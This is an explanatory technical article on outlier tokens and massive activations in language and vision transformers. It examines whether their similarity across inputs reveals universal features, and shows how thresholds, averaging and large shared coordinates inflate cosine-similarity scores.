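# Do outlier features that look the same for every input reveal universal features of a neural network?

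## Outlier tokens and the claim that they reveal shared features

Outlier tokens appear in most large transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models and many image models. A transformer splits its input into pieces called tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers. For a few tokens, the outliers, some of these numbers grow hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, and their lists look almost the same whatever the input. Some researchers take this sameness as a sign of a feature that all inputs share. Others attribute it to a constant stored in the network's weights during training, or to the way researchers measure similarity.

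### Tokens, blocks and normalisation

In a language model, the tokens are words or fragments of words. A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of small square patches and treats each patch as a token. It often adds one extra token, the class token, whose final vector summarizes the whole image. Each token has a hidden vector of $d$ numbers, called its coordinates or dimensions. In LLaMA2-7B, an open language model from Meta, $d$ is 4,096.

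A stack of blocks then revises these vectors. Each block reads the current vector, computes an update and adds it:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{norm}(h_i))$$

Each block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so a huge value added by an early block stays there until a later block adds its negative. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that one or two early blocks add the extreme values in the Llama and Qwen families of language models, and a few blocks near the end cancel them.

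Each block is either a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, or an attention block, which moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention block assigns weights to the other tokens and to the token itself, then adds up their "value" vectors in those proportions. The weights come from comparing the receiving token's "query" vector with each token's "key" vector. A function called softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. In language models, a causal mask blocks attention to later tokens, while in a vision transformer every patch can attend to every other patch. An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention even though its content has little relevance to the tokens that attend to it.

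The "norm" in the formula is layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector before a block reads it. The common variant in language models is RMSNorm, which (leaving aside a learned weight per coordinate) is

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

so every vector comes out with the same length. This has a large effect on a vector with one giant entry. Take $d = 4{,}096$, one entry of 2,000 and all others at 0.2. After RMSNorm the giant entry is about 64 and the others are about 0.006. In an ordinary vector, with every entry at 0.2, each entry would come out as 1. The small entries of the outlier are still there, but the next block receives them some 150 times fainter.

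### Where outlier tokens appear

An outlier token, also called a high-norm token, is a token whose hidden vector has a far larger norm (length), or a far larger single entry, than the other tokens of the same input. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a single extreme entry in such a vector a massive activation in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. Their rule of thumb is that an entry qualifies if its magnitude is above 100 and roughly 1,000 times the median of the hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry is about 2,600 and the median is about 0.2. For a short sentence, each layer of this model has about 40,000 entries, and at most four of them are massive activations.

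In language models, the outliers appear at tokens that carry little meaning. LLaMA2-7B has them at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, always in coordinates 1415 and 2533. LLaMA2-13B has them only at the first token, in coordinates 2100 and 4743. In Mixtral-8x7B, they also appear at other delimiters and at words such as "and" and "of". Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested every vocabulary token in first position in seven models and found that almost any token can become an outlier token there. In each model, more than 98% of the tokens did so, though they rarely did later in a text.

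In images, the outliers have no such fixed position. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues studied DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained without labels, and found that the outliers fall on patches that closely resemble their neighbours, typically in uniform background. In the largest version, most patch vectors have a norm between 0 and 100, but 2.37% have a norm above 150. The outliers separate from the other patches around layer 15 of 40 and appear only after a third of training. Only the three largest of the six model sizes compared had them.

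That last result depends on how outlier tokens are defined, and researchers do not agree on a definition. Darcet and colleagues chose a cutoff by eye, from a distribution of norms at the network's output that had two clear humps. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) takes the top 2% by norm in each model. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, take the top 2.37% at layer 8 of DINOv2-small, a size at which Darcet and colleagues saw no outliers. A percentile cutoff always selects some tokens, even if the model has no separate group with very large norms. So a finding about "outlier tokens" in a small model may only describe tokens at the upper end of the ordinary range.

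### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

The hidden vectors of one input form a table with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate. An outlier token is an unusual row, and a massive activation is one cell in that row. An outlier dimension is a column with large values for most or all tokens. People often confuse the three because they all involve large numbers in fixed coordinates.

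Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether massive activations occur in outlier dimensions. They used the 2022 criterion of Dettmers and colleagues, who call these dimensions "outlier features". A coordinate counts if its magnitude exceeds 6.0 in more than 25% of layers and for more than 6% of tokens, on more than 90 of 100 sequences. LLaMA2-7B had 10 such coordinates and LLaMA2-13B had 25. None of these had massive activations. A coordinate that is large at only two tokens out of 4,096 could never reach the 6% threshold, so the test shows only that the coordinates with massive activations are not also large at ordinary tokens.

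This holds for those two models but not for all. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined newer models in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*. In Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, coordinates 1806 and 1423 both exceed 1,000 at the first token, but coordinate 1423 is also large at most other tokens, which makes it an outlier dimension as well. Other models have outlier dimensions without massive activations. One is GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. Another is the large version of MAE, a vision model that Sun, Chen and colleagues examined, where coordinate 927 is uniformly high across all tokens and no single patch stands out.

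Training experiments support the same conclusion. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained small versions of the language model GPT-2 with a modified softmax that lets attention weights sum to less than one. The share of attention on the first token fell from 46% to 4%, but the outlier dimensions remained. They disappeared only with a different optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters during training.

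An outlier dimension makes all tokens look alike, including ordinary ones. So if a study finds that outlier tokens resemble each other across inputs, it also has to show that ordinary tokens in the same model do not.

### The claim, and what "universal" could mean

The claim comes from *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (Kim, Yeom and colleagues, 2025), a paper about quantisation, not interpretability. Quantisation means storing and multiplying a network's numbers at low precision to save time and memory. With 8 bits, only 256 levels cover the whole range, so a single entry of 100 can make the steps between levels so wide that entries of 0.3 round to zero. Because of such errors, simple 8-bit quantisation cut the accuracy of SigLIP2, an image model from Google, from 78% to 26% on a standard classification test.

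Kim and colleagues' remedy, RegCache, averages outlier tokens from a set of reference images and inserts copies of the average when the network processes a new image. This could work only if outlier tokens from different images were interchangeable, so the team compared them and found that they were far more alike across images than normal tokens were. They inferred from this that outliers have components "largely independent of the input image" and that these "may represent shared features that persist across samples".

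Kim and colleagues word the claim carefully. They write that the similarity "suggests" that the outliers contain such components, which need not be all they contain, and they use "may" for the part about features. The samples are images, not models. They report the pattern in several image models, but they search for a new set of tokens in each one and never compare outlier tokens between models. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the tokens they insert as "semantically meaningless", which seems inconsistent with "shared features" if a feature is supposed to mean something. They are probably using "feature" as engineers do, for whatever a hidden vector contains. A figure caption mentions a "universal register", but it is universal only in that one register serves every image.

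A feature can be *universal across inputs*, meaning that it is present in one model for every input, or *universal across models*, meaning that it arises again in models trained independently from different random starting weights. Interpretability researchers usually care about the second, stronger sense, because it would mean that a feature reflects the data or the task rather than the accidents of one training run. The evidence from Kim and colleagues concerns only universality across inputs.

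Kim and colleagues took their vectors from inside the feed-forward blocks, at the input to the second of the two linear layers, rather than from the residual stream. This matters when comparing their results with other work. By their measure, even the Base size of DINOv2 has troublesome outliers. Simple 8-bit quantisation drops its accuracy from 83% to 19%, and treating the outlier tokens separately brings it back to 77%. Yet Base is one of the sizes in which Darcet and colleagues saw no outliers at the output.

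### Four readings

If outlier tokens in a given model look nearly the same for every input, there are at least four possible explanations of what they are.

The simplest interpretation is that the vector is a constant, in effect a model parameter that appears in the activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues hold this view and call massive activations biases, meaning numbers that a network adds regardless of the input. Across 100 sequences, the largest entry by magnitude in LLaMA2-13B averaged −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6, about 1% of the mean's magnitude. In LLaMA2-7B, the figure was about 5.5%. In both models, the standard deviation of a median-sized entry exceeded its mean. Sun, Canziani and colleagues similarly use the term "implicit parameters".

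A constant vector can still do work that depends on the input. Suppose a token puts attention weight $p$ on a sink with value vector $v_s$, and let $u$ be the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors. The attention output is

$$p\,v_s + (1-p)\,u$$

If $v_s$ is close to zero, only $(1-p)\,u$ remains. The sink never changes, but $p$ depends on the query of the token that attends to it, so the sink scales the rest of the attention output by an amount that varies with context. An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* by training five versions of GPT-2. Outliers still formed when they added a fixed learned vector to the attention output, and when they added a vector whose strength varied with context. Outliers disappeared in the two versions that had another way to scale the attention output according to context. One of these used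 the same modification that Sun, Chen and colleagues had used to remove massive activations, a result they had taken as evidence for a bias. This experiment favours scaling as the explanation, but it doesn't dispute that the vector is constant.

Another account is that the outlier marks places with no content. On this view, the vector is the same for every input because it always means the same thing, and only its position varies. The outliers that Darcet and colleagues found in background patches fit this account well. So does an experiment by Kim and colleagues, who blacked out the background of test images to make the empty patches easy to spot. Outliers then emerged in earlier layers and grew larger, whereas removing the foreground changed almost nothing. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a related "no-op" account, in which sink tokens receive very high attention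 but have near-zero value outputs, so attending to them has almost no effect. The first token of a text fits less well, because almost any word becomes an outlier there, so the vector, if it marks anything, marks the first position rather than a lack of content.

A different possibility is that the sameness is only on the surface. Write the outlier vector for an input $x$ as

$$v(x) = \mu + r(x)$$

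where $\mu$, the shared component, is the mean over many inputs and $r(x)$ is the input-specific part. If $\mu$ is huge, any two outlier vectors will look alike even when $r(x)$ is full of detail about the image. Darcet and colleagues proposed that the network recycles redundant patches as storage for information about the image as a whole, and *Beyond Semantics* (2026) restates the idea as the standard account. Varma and colleagues also think that the outliers have content, but of a humbler sort, mainly background and texture, with the caveat about their small model. On either version the interesting part is what remains after subtracting the thing that all the outliers share.

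Finally, the shared component might be a feature that independently trained models have in common. Of the four accounts, only this one would make outlier tokens universal in the stronger sense. An and colleagues found outliers with similar patterns in LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral, Falcon, MPT, OPT and Phi-2, but similar patterns do not establish that the models share a feature. All these models use softmax attention and normalisation, and if those parts create a need for a constant, each model may learn a different one. The outlier coordinates differ even between two sizes of LLaMA2, though this proves little either way because the numbering of coordinates is arbitrary. Fine-tuned versions keep the outliers of their parent model almost unchanged, but they inherit its weights and so are not independent.

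The accounts lead to different predictions:

| Reading | Vector after subtracting the shared component | Position of the outlier | Replacing the vector with the mean | A second, independently trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Built-in constant | Little but noise | No prediction | No loss | May have a different constant |
| "No content" marker | Little but noise | Follows empty regions | No loss if the position stays the same | May use a different marker |
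| Hidden carrier | Predicts facts about the input | No firm prediction | Loss on tasks that use those facts | No prediction |
| Cross-model feature | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Has a counterpart with the same role |

These accounts are compatible. One vector could have a constant shared component, a position that depends on the image, and an input-specific part that carries some content. Evidence for the constant component is therefore not automatically evidence against input-specific content, although papers on the subject sometimes treat it that way.

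### Why a constant is an odd sort of feature

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the observation that outliers hardly change with the input. Kim and colleagues saw this in outlier tokens across images and suggested that the tokens reveal shared features. Kaul and colleagues saw that the outlier coordinates of language models are the same for every text and hypothesised that they are an artefact of the optimiser and match no meaningful feature of the input. Qiu and colleagues similarly argue that outlier dimensions are not tied to particular inputs, which suggests that they do not pass on "data-specific features".

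Most of this disagreement is about the word. In interpretability a feature is usually a property that some inputs have and others lack, such as the presence of a dog or the use of the past tense, together with the direction in the hidden vectors that tracks it. A direction that is always on, to the same degree, tracks nothing. Information theory makes the point exact. The mutual information between the input $X$ and a vector $V$ is

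$$I(X;V) = H(V) - H(V \mid X)$$

where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about $V$ before and after learning $X$. If $V$ is strictly constant, both terms are zero, and so is the mutual information. A linear probe (a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden vectors to test what can be read from them) could do no better on such a vector than give the most common answer every time. And if perfect similarity across inputs means zero information about the input, a higher similarity score is not by itself stronger evidence for a meaningful feature.

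In some language models, this constancy follows from the design. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the causal mask prevents the hidden states of a fixed first token from depending on the text that follows. Many models begin every text with the same special token, so its vector at each layer is identical for all texts. It is more informative that different first words end up with nearly the same vector, and still more informative that patches from different images do, since a patch's vector can depend on the whole image.

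The argument covers only strict constants, so outlier vectors could still carry information about the input in three ways. One is through small variation around the mean. In exact arithmetic, adding a fixed $\mu$ to $r(x)$ removes no information about the input, however large $\mu$ is. Variation of 1% around the mean is therefore not necessarily noise. But normalisation makes $r(x)$ small in the next block's input, so later blocks may make little use of it even if a probe can decode it.

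The position of an outlier can also carry information about the input, even if its vector never changes. If an image has 256 patches and exactly one outlier, the outlier's position could carry up to $\log_2 256 = 8$ bits. If a network puts outliers on empty background, their positions show roughly where the background is. An outlier on the first token of a text gives no such information, because its position is always the same.

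Finally, whether a feature looks constant depends on which inputs are compared. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, measured a different shared direction in the language model Phi-2, the average over ordinary tokens, excluding the attention sinks at the start. Averages from different samples of prose had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.98, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. The similarity between the prose average and the average from computer code was only 0.76 to 0.84, and with a single repeated token it was close to zero. The direction would have looked constant if only prose had been tested. Outlier tokens may well vary less than this, but photographs from one collection are not enough to show that they do.

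## How similar outlier tokens are across inputs

Kim and colleagues' suggestion that outliers represent shared features depends on one comparison in one model. Two other teams made similar measurements in other models and found higher similarity. But the teams chose different tokens, read them at different points in the network and compared them with different baselines, and each of these choices changes the result.

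All of them compare directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Lengths cancel out, so a vector and a copy ten times as long have a cosine of 1. Some researchers report the cosine and others the angle. With hundreds of coordinates, two random vectors are almost always close to perpendicular, so unrelated tokens should be nearly 90 degrees apart.

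### The measurements

Kim and colleagues ran 64 random photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, through SigLIP-B/16, the predecessor of SigLIP2. They took token vectors from inside a middle feed-forward block, selected those with the largest single entry, and compared them between pairs of images. The mean cosine similarity was 0.89 ± 0.07 for these outlier tokens and 0.26 ± 0.10 for normal tokens.

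In *SINDER*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) examined the last layer of the largest DINOv2 model on 500 random ImageNet images. The outliers had an average norm of 434.0, against 57.6 for normal patches. Two outliers in the same image were on average 3.1 degrees apart, compared with 72.8 degrees for all pairs of patches in an image. The team then averaged the outliers within each image, and the angles between these averages came to 5.5 degrees across images. They concluded that the outliers hold almost no local or global information about the input. This contradicts Darcet and colleagues' proposal that the network uses these patches to store information about the whole image.

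The same researchers, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, then studied language models in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025). They ran 1,000 random rows of WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia text, through eight models and collected every hidden vector, from all positions and layers, whose norm exceeded a threshold. They chose each model's threshold by looking at plots of the norms. The average angle between two of the collected vectors ranged from 1.0 to 8.0 degrees. They give no figure for ordinary tokens.

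*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the first token of Qwen3-4B across several inputs from different tasks. Massive activations appear at layer 7, and after that layer the first token's direction stays nearly the same across layers and inputs. The paper shows this in a heatmap and reports no average.

| Model | Source | Vectors compared | Where read | Mean angle | Cosine |
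| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SigLIP-B/16 | Kim and colleagues | Outliers, different images | Inside a middle feed-forward block | 27° | 0.89 |
| SigLIP-B/16 | Kim and colleagues | Normal tokens, different images | Inside a middle feed-forward block | 75° | 0.26 |
| DINOv2 giant | Wang and colleagues | Outliers, same image | Last layer | 3.1° | 0.9985 |
| DINOv2 giant | Wang and colleagues | Per-image averages of outliers | Last layer | 5.5° | 0.9954 |
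| DINOv2 giant | Wang and colleagues | All patches, same image | Last layer | 72.8° | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Wang and colleagues | Tokens with norm above 8,000 | All layers | 1.00° | 0.9998 |
| GPT2-medium | Wang and colleagues | Tokens with norm above 3,000 | All layers | 1.49° | 0.9997 |
| MPT-7B | Wang and colleagues | Tokens with norm above 1,500 | All layers | 2.81° | 0.9988 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Wang and colleagues | Tokens with norm above 500 | All layers | 3.12° | 0.9985 |
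| Falcon2-11B | Wang and colleagues | Tokens with norm above 3,000 | All layers | 4.11° | 0.9974 |
| Vicuna1.5-7B | Wang and colleagues | Tokens with norm above 400 | All layers | 4.15° | 0.9974 |
| Phi3-medium | Wang and colleagues | Tokens with norm above 2,500 | All layers | 5.31° | 0.9957 |
| Pythia-160M | Wang and colleagues | Tokens with norm above 200 | All layers | 8.01° | 0.9902 |
| Qwen3-4B | Shi and colleagues | First token, different inputs | Each layer | No average | No average |

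The angles for SigLIP and the cosines for the other models are approximate conversions, because the cosine of an average angle is not exactly the average cosine. For angles of a few degrees, the difference is small.

A cosine of 0.89 looks close to 0.99, but it describes a much looser cluster. Recall the split of an outlier vector into a shared component $\mu$ and an input-specific part $r(x)$. If the input-specific parts of different tokens are equally long, unrelated to each other and perpendicular to $\mu$, then

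$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

At a similarity of 0.89, the input-specific part is about 35% as long as the shared component, compared with about 7% at 0.9954. The comparison that prompted the claim about shared features found the lowest outlier similarity in the table. Part of the gap may come from where Kim and colleagues read their vectors, since everyone else used the residual stream.

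### Choices that change the number

All of these researchers except Shi and colleagues selected tokens by size before comparing them. Suppose an outlier is a large multiple of one fixed direction plus a remainder of length 50. If the large part has length 500, two such tokens are about 8 degrees apart. If it has length 2,000, they are about 2 degrees apart. A higher threshold therefore gives a smaller average angle even if the network stays the same. In the table, Pythia-160M has the lowest threshold and the largest angle, while Qwen2.5-1.5B has the highest threshold and the smallest angle. The models in between don't follow this pattern consistently, so the threshold can't be the whole explanation.

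However, tokens selected by size aren't necessarily similar, because the largest entry could fall in a different coordinate each time, which would make the tokens nearly perpendicular. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) compared the strongest outlier patch with a random non-outlier patch across 1,000 ImageNet images in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, an open version of the image model CLIP. The comparison used the feed-forward block of layer 6, just before the outliers appear. Fewer than ten neurons had consistently high activations for the outlier patch. Kim and colleagues measured the same kind of activation in SigLIP. So in a model similar to SigLIP, and with a much larger sample, outliers are large in the same few coordinates from one image to the next.

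A threshold also excludes inputs that produce no outlier, so they don't affect the average angle. In the vocabulary test by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 106 of the 151,936 tokens of Qwen3-8B did not become outliers in first position, and neither did 2,477 tokens of Qwen2.5-7B. Most were rare characters from scripts with little training text, and their embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first block) had hardly changed from their random starting values. These fractions are small, but the average angle would look just as small if half of all inputs produced no outlier, so researchers need to report how often outliers occur as well as how similar they are.

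Selecting tokens by direction would be worse, because the selection itself would make the measured similarity high. Wang and colleagues' method for repairing DINOv2 selects patches this way, flagging those that align unusually well with a direction computed from the weights. That is reasonable for a repair, but not for measuring how similar the patches are.

Averaging before comparing can also raise the similarity, because random differences between tokens partly cancel. The typical angle between single outliers from different DINOv2 images is therefore probably somewhat larger than the 5.5 degrees between per-image averages. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case. The study examined whether language models represent related words in similar ways, and at first it averaged the vectors of all tokens in each input.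 In models with a causal mask, the cosine between these averages was about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, including random pairs, because one early token dominated the average. The study had to leave out position 0 to get a usable measurement.

In LLaMA2-7B, a shared outlier can easily make unrelated vectors look almost identical. If a vector has 4,096 entries and a typical entry is 0.2, an ordinary vector has a length of about 13, and the sum of nine unrelated ones has a length of about 39. Adding the same outlier, of length 2,600, to two such sums that have nothing in common raises their cosine similarity to 0.9998.

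Similarity also depends on the layer. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that outlier tokens differ from each other just before the block that adds the extreme values, but have cosine similarities close to 1.0 just after it. Wang and colleagues measured the jump in the average norm of first tokens, from 3.49 to 932.25 in a single feed-forward block. The earlier vector, which depends on the word, is still part of the sum but accounts for less than half a percent of its length. If the block added exactly the same vector to every token, and the earlier vectors were unrelated, the results would be about 0.3 degrees apart. The measured average angle for LLaMA2-7B is ten times that, so either the block adds slightly different vectors to different tokens, or later blocks introduce differences.

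Wang and colleagues pooled vectors from all layers, which is more likely to raise the average angle than lower it, because the pool includes any differences between layers. Pooling also counts the same token many times with an almost unchanged vector, but this has little effect on the average, since only about 0.1% of pairs come from the same row if 1,000 rows contribute equally. Pooling would be a poor choice for DINOv2 because, according to the same paper, its outlier direction varies from layer to layer. Its outliers could be almost identical across images within each layer and still look quite different in a pooled comparison.

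The baseline of ordinary tokens is often weak or missing. Of the teams in the table, only Kim and colleagues compared ordinary tokens across inputs. The DINOv2 baseline compares ordinary patches only within the same image, but the 72.8-degree angle between them is enough to rule out a direction that dominates every patch. Ordinary patches from different images presumably have even less in common. The eight language models have no baseline, so although their outliers may be unusual, the angles alone do not prove it.

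Finally, the samples are narrow. The image measurements all used ImageNet photographs, and the largest text measurement used only Wikipedia. Kim and colleagues have some indirect evidence that the similarity extends beyond ImageNet. The average outlier they built from ImageNet images also helped quantised models on seven other collections, including pictures of food, cars and surface textures. With CLIP, accuracy rose by 12 to 41 percentage points. But their method also deletes the remaining outliers, so the gain may not come from the inserted average alone.

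### The first token of a text

In language models that begin every text with the same start token, the causal mask makes the cosine similarity between inputs at that position exactly 1 at every layer. This would also be true in an untrained network with random weights, so a similarity score that includes this position partly measures how the input is formatted.

Qwen3 has no such start token. The first position holds the first token of the input, so when inputs begin with different tokens, their vectors start out different, and any similarity at layer 7 must come from what the network does to them. Shi and colleagues chose Qwen3-4B for this reason. But if a chat template placed the same marker in front of every input, the comparison would be trivial again.

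They also tested inputs from about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens long, including commonsense questions, mathematical problems and open-ended continuations, and massive activations always appeared at the same layer. But the first token cannot attend to anything after it, so the length of the text doesn't affect its vector, and the task can matter only through the opening token. The real sample size is therefore the number of different opening tokens, which is small in a comparison of "several" inputs.

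The vocabulary test by Sun, Canziani and colleagues covers far more opening tokens, but it checks only whether each one becomes an outlier, not the direction of its vector. They explain that the word matters so little because a first token can attend only to itself, so for that token every attention block reduces to a fixed linear map, the same for all texts. Wang and colleagues fed LLaMA2-7B random embeddings that correspond to no word. In first position, even these ended up with higher norms than ordinary tokens, though sometimes lower than those of real words in the same position.

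Outliers later in a text should be a harder test, since they can attend to what came before. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) examined Llama-AVSR, a language model adapted to transcribe speech from sound and video. Some tokens in the middle of its input also became attention sinks. From layer 2 onwards, their vectors pointed in almost the same direction as the start token's. In one example, the vectors at positions 0, 20 and 21 were closely aligned. The fixed start token is useful here because it provides a constant reference for tokens whose content varies.

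Although delimiters such as full stops can attend to earlier text, that text has little influence on their vectors, which is largely why the vectors are stable across contexts. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that delimiters attend mainly to themselves in the early layers, so the network processes them much like first tokens. When Wang and colleagues removed all attention blocks from LLaMA2-7B and fed in one token at a time, the full stop still had one of the five highest norms in the vocabulary.

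None of this applies to vision transformers, which have no causal mask. They have some of the lower similarities in the table, but their results are more informative than the near-perfect similarities of language models.

### Independent of which input?

When a network has more than one input, its activations can be sensitive to one but not another. Diffusion transformers, for example, generate an image from random noise by removing a little of it at each step, and they receive both a text prompt and a timestep, a number that encodes how much noise is left. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured massive activations in several of these models, including Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux. The size of these activations was nearly constant across 1,000 prompts but grew steadily during generation, as the noise decreased. Varying only the prompt, at one fixed timestep,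 would have made the size seem independent of the input.

The architecture offers an explanation. Each block multiplies its update by a set of scaling factors, one per coordinate, before adding it:

$$z_{k+1} = z_k + \alpha_k\, D_k(z_k, t, c), \qquad \alpha_k = \mathrm{MLP}_k(t, c)$$

Here $z_k$ is the hidden state, $D_k$ the block, $t$ the timestep and $c$ the text. A small network computes the factors $\alpha_k$ from both $t$ and $c$, but in practice they depend mostly on $t$. Gan and colleagues found that the largest factors are in the coordinates with massive activations.

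This result concerns outlier dimensions, such as coordinate 810 in Stable Diffusion 3, which is large in every image patch, rather than outlier tokens. Gan and colleagues also measured size, not direction. Although the size barely depends on the prompt, the values in these coordinates vary from patch to patch and form structured patterns over the image.

No study in the table varied the input this systematically for outlier tokens. A counterpart to Tuomi's comparison of prose with computer code would need to compare photographs with drawings, X-rays and blank images, or English text with code and other languages, and report the angles separately for each pair of categories. An average over a mixed sample could hide a category in which the direction is different.

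### What the remaining degrees could contain

The angles Wang and colleagues report are not enough to support their conclusion that DINOv2's outliers contain almost no information about the input, and are, if anything, evidence against it. Two single outliers from one image are 3.1 degrees apart, while the averages of two images' outliers are 5.5 degrees apart. If outliers differed only because of random noise, averaging would cancel some of the noise, and the averages would be no further apart than the single outliers. So the outliers of one image seem to share something that the outliers of other images lack.

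A rough estimate of its size is possible. Write each outlier as

$$v = \mu + a(x) + e$$

where $a(x)$ is the same for all outliers in image $x$ and $e$ differs from token to token. If these parts are unrelated and perpendicular to $\mu$, the two angles imply that $a(x)$ is around 6 or 7% as long as $\mu$. With an average outlier norm of 434, that is a length of about 24 to 29, or nearly half the norm of an entire normal patch. This is a calculation from two averages, and $a(x)$ might reflect something as dull as the brightness of the image or how many outliers it has. But it is too large to dismiss as noise without testing whether a probe can read anything from it.

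The measurements establish that the outlier direction is universal across inputs, at least for the kinds of input that researchers have tried, but none of them compares two models. A high cosine also does not by itself show that two outliers agree in most of their coordinates. Kim and colleagues prove in an appendix that if both outliers have a sufficiently large entry in the same coordinate, it pushes the cosine towards 1 whatever the other entries are.

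## Why a few large coordinates make cosine similarity high

A dot product adds up one product per coordinate, so a coordinate in which both vectors are very large can outweigh hundreds of others. Kim and colleagues explain their own similarity score this way, using a short lemma about vectors with a single spike. They call it a stylised example, but the same algebra applies to every cosine that researchers have reported for outlier tokens. An average cosine therefore gives only limited information about the rest of the vector.

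### The lemma

By the lemma, if we add the same positive number $C$ to coordinate $i$ of any two vectors $x$ and $y$, their cosine similarity tends to 1 as $C$ grows. If we instead add $C$ to coordinate $i$ of one vector and a different coordinate $j$ of the other, their cosine similarity tends to 0.

The proof only needs the cosine written out:

$$\cos(x',y') = \frac{x\cdot y + C(x_i+y_i) + C^2}{\sqrt{\lVert x\rVert^2+2Cx_i+C^2}\;\sqrt{\lVert y\rVert^2+2Cy_i+C^2}}$$

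Dividing the numerator and denominator by $C^2$ turns each $C^2$ term into 1 and leaves every other term divided by $C$ or $C^2$. Those other terms go to 0 as $C$ grows, so the cosine tends to 1. If $C$ is instead added to different coordinates, $i$ in $x$ and $j$ in $y$, the numerator is $x\cdot y + C(x_j+y_i)$. It has no $C^2$ term, while the denominator still grows like $C^2$, so the cosine tends to 0.

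The lemma holds for any $x$ and $y$. Even if $y=-x$, a large enough shared spike makes the vectors nearly parallel. The spike must have the same sign in both vectors, because with $+C$ in one and $-C$ in the other, the cosine tends to −1 as $C$ grows.

To see how large the spike has to be, suppose each vector has 768 coordinates, the width of a token in SigLIP-B/16, and fill them with unrelated random values of mean 0 and variance 1. Each vector then has a squared length of about 768, and the dot product of the two is close to zero. Adding the spike gives

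$$\cos \approx \frac{C^2}{C^2+768}$$

A spike of 28 gives a cosine of 0.5, a spike of 79 gives 0.89, and a spike of 276 gives 0.99.

Kim and colleagues' measurement differs from this example in two ways. First, they read their vectors inside a feed-forward block, where a model of this size normally has 3,072 coordinates, so the spike would have to be about 158 to produce a cosine of 0.89. Second, normal tokens at that point already have a cosine of 0.26, not 0. If the other coordinates of outlier tokens are as alike as those of normal tokens, a spike of about 133 is enough. A single coordinate could therefore account for the whole gap between 0.26 and 0.89. The score is compatible with outlier tokens that are no more alike than normal tokens in the remaining 3,071 coordinates, and also with outlier tokens that agree in many of them.

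### From one spike to any shared mean

The shared addition does not have to sit in one coordinate. Rotating all the vectors together leaves their cosines unchanged, so the same algebra holds for a shared vector that points in any direction, including one spread thinly over every coordinate. Take the earlier split of an outlier vector into a shared component $\mu$ and an input-specific part $r(x)$. Let $\sigma$ be the list of standard deviations, one per coordinate, and let

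$$g = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

be the length of the mean divided by the total spread. In these terms, the earlier formula for the cosine of two outliers gives an expected cosine $c$, for two inputs drawn independently, of roughly

$$c \approx \frac{g^2}{1+g^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g \approx \sqrt{\frac{c}{1-c}}$$

This is an approximation because the lengths vary, but it becomes exact if every vector is first rescaled to length 1. If $m$ is the mean of the rescaled vectors, the expected cosine of an independent pair is $\lVert m\rVert^2$, the squared spread is $1-\lVert m\rVert^2$, and the formula follows. The average cosine is therefore another way of writing the ratio of mean to spread. Two models can have the same average cosine even if the spread is pure noise in one and a detailed description of the image in the other.

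Models with the same average cosine can spread their variance over very different numbers of directions. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, compared random pairs of hidden states in 21 language models and found average cosines from 0.86 to 0.99. Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B both averaged 0.99, but two directions held 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B, while OPT-6.7B needed 3,477 directions to reach the same share.

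Converting cosines to $g$ also makes high values easier to compare. Kim and colleagues' 0.89 corresponds to a $g$ of about 2.8, and the 0.26 for normal tokens to about 0.6. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, studied a version of the largest DINOv2 model with register tokens, which are extra tokens without image content that take over the role of outlier patches. In the penultimate layer, the same register had by far the highest norm for every image, and its average cosine across images was 0.9989, which corresponds to a $g$ of about 30. The two cosines differ by 0.11, but the register's mean is more than ten times as large relative to its spread as the mean of Kim and colleagues' outliers.

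A related diagnostic is the mean-norm ratio, the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses it alongside the cosine of random pairs. If all vectors have the same length, the ratio is the square root of the expected cosine, so high values of both count as a single finding.

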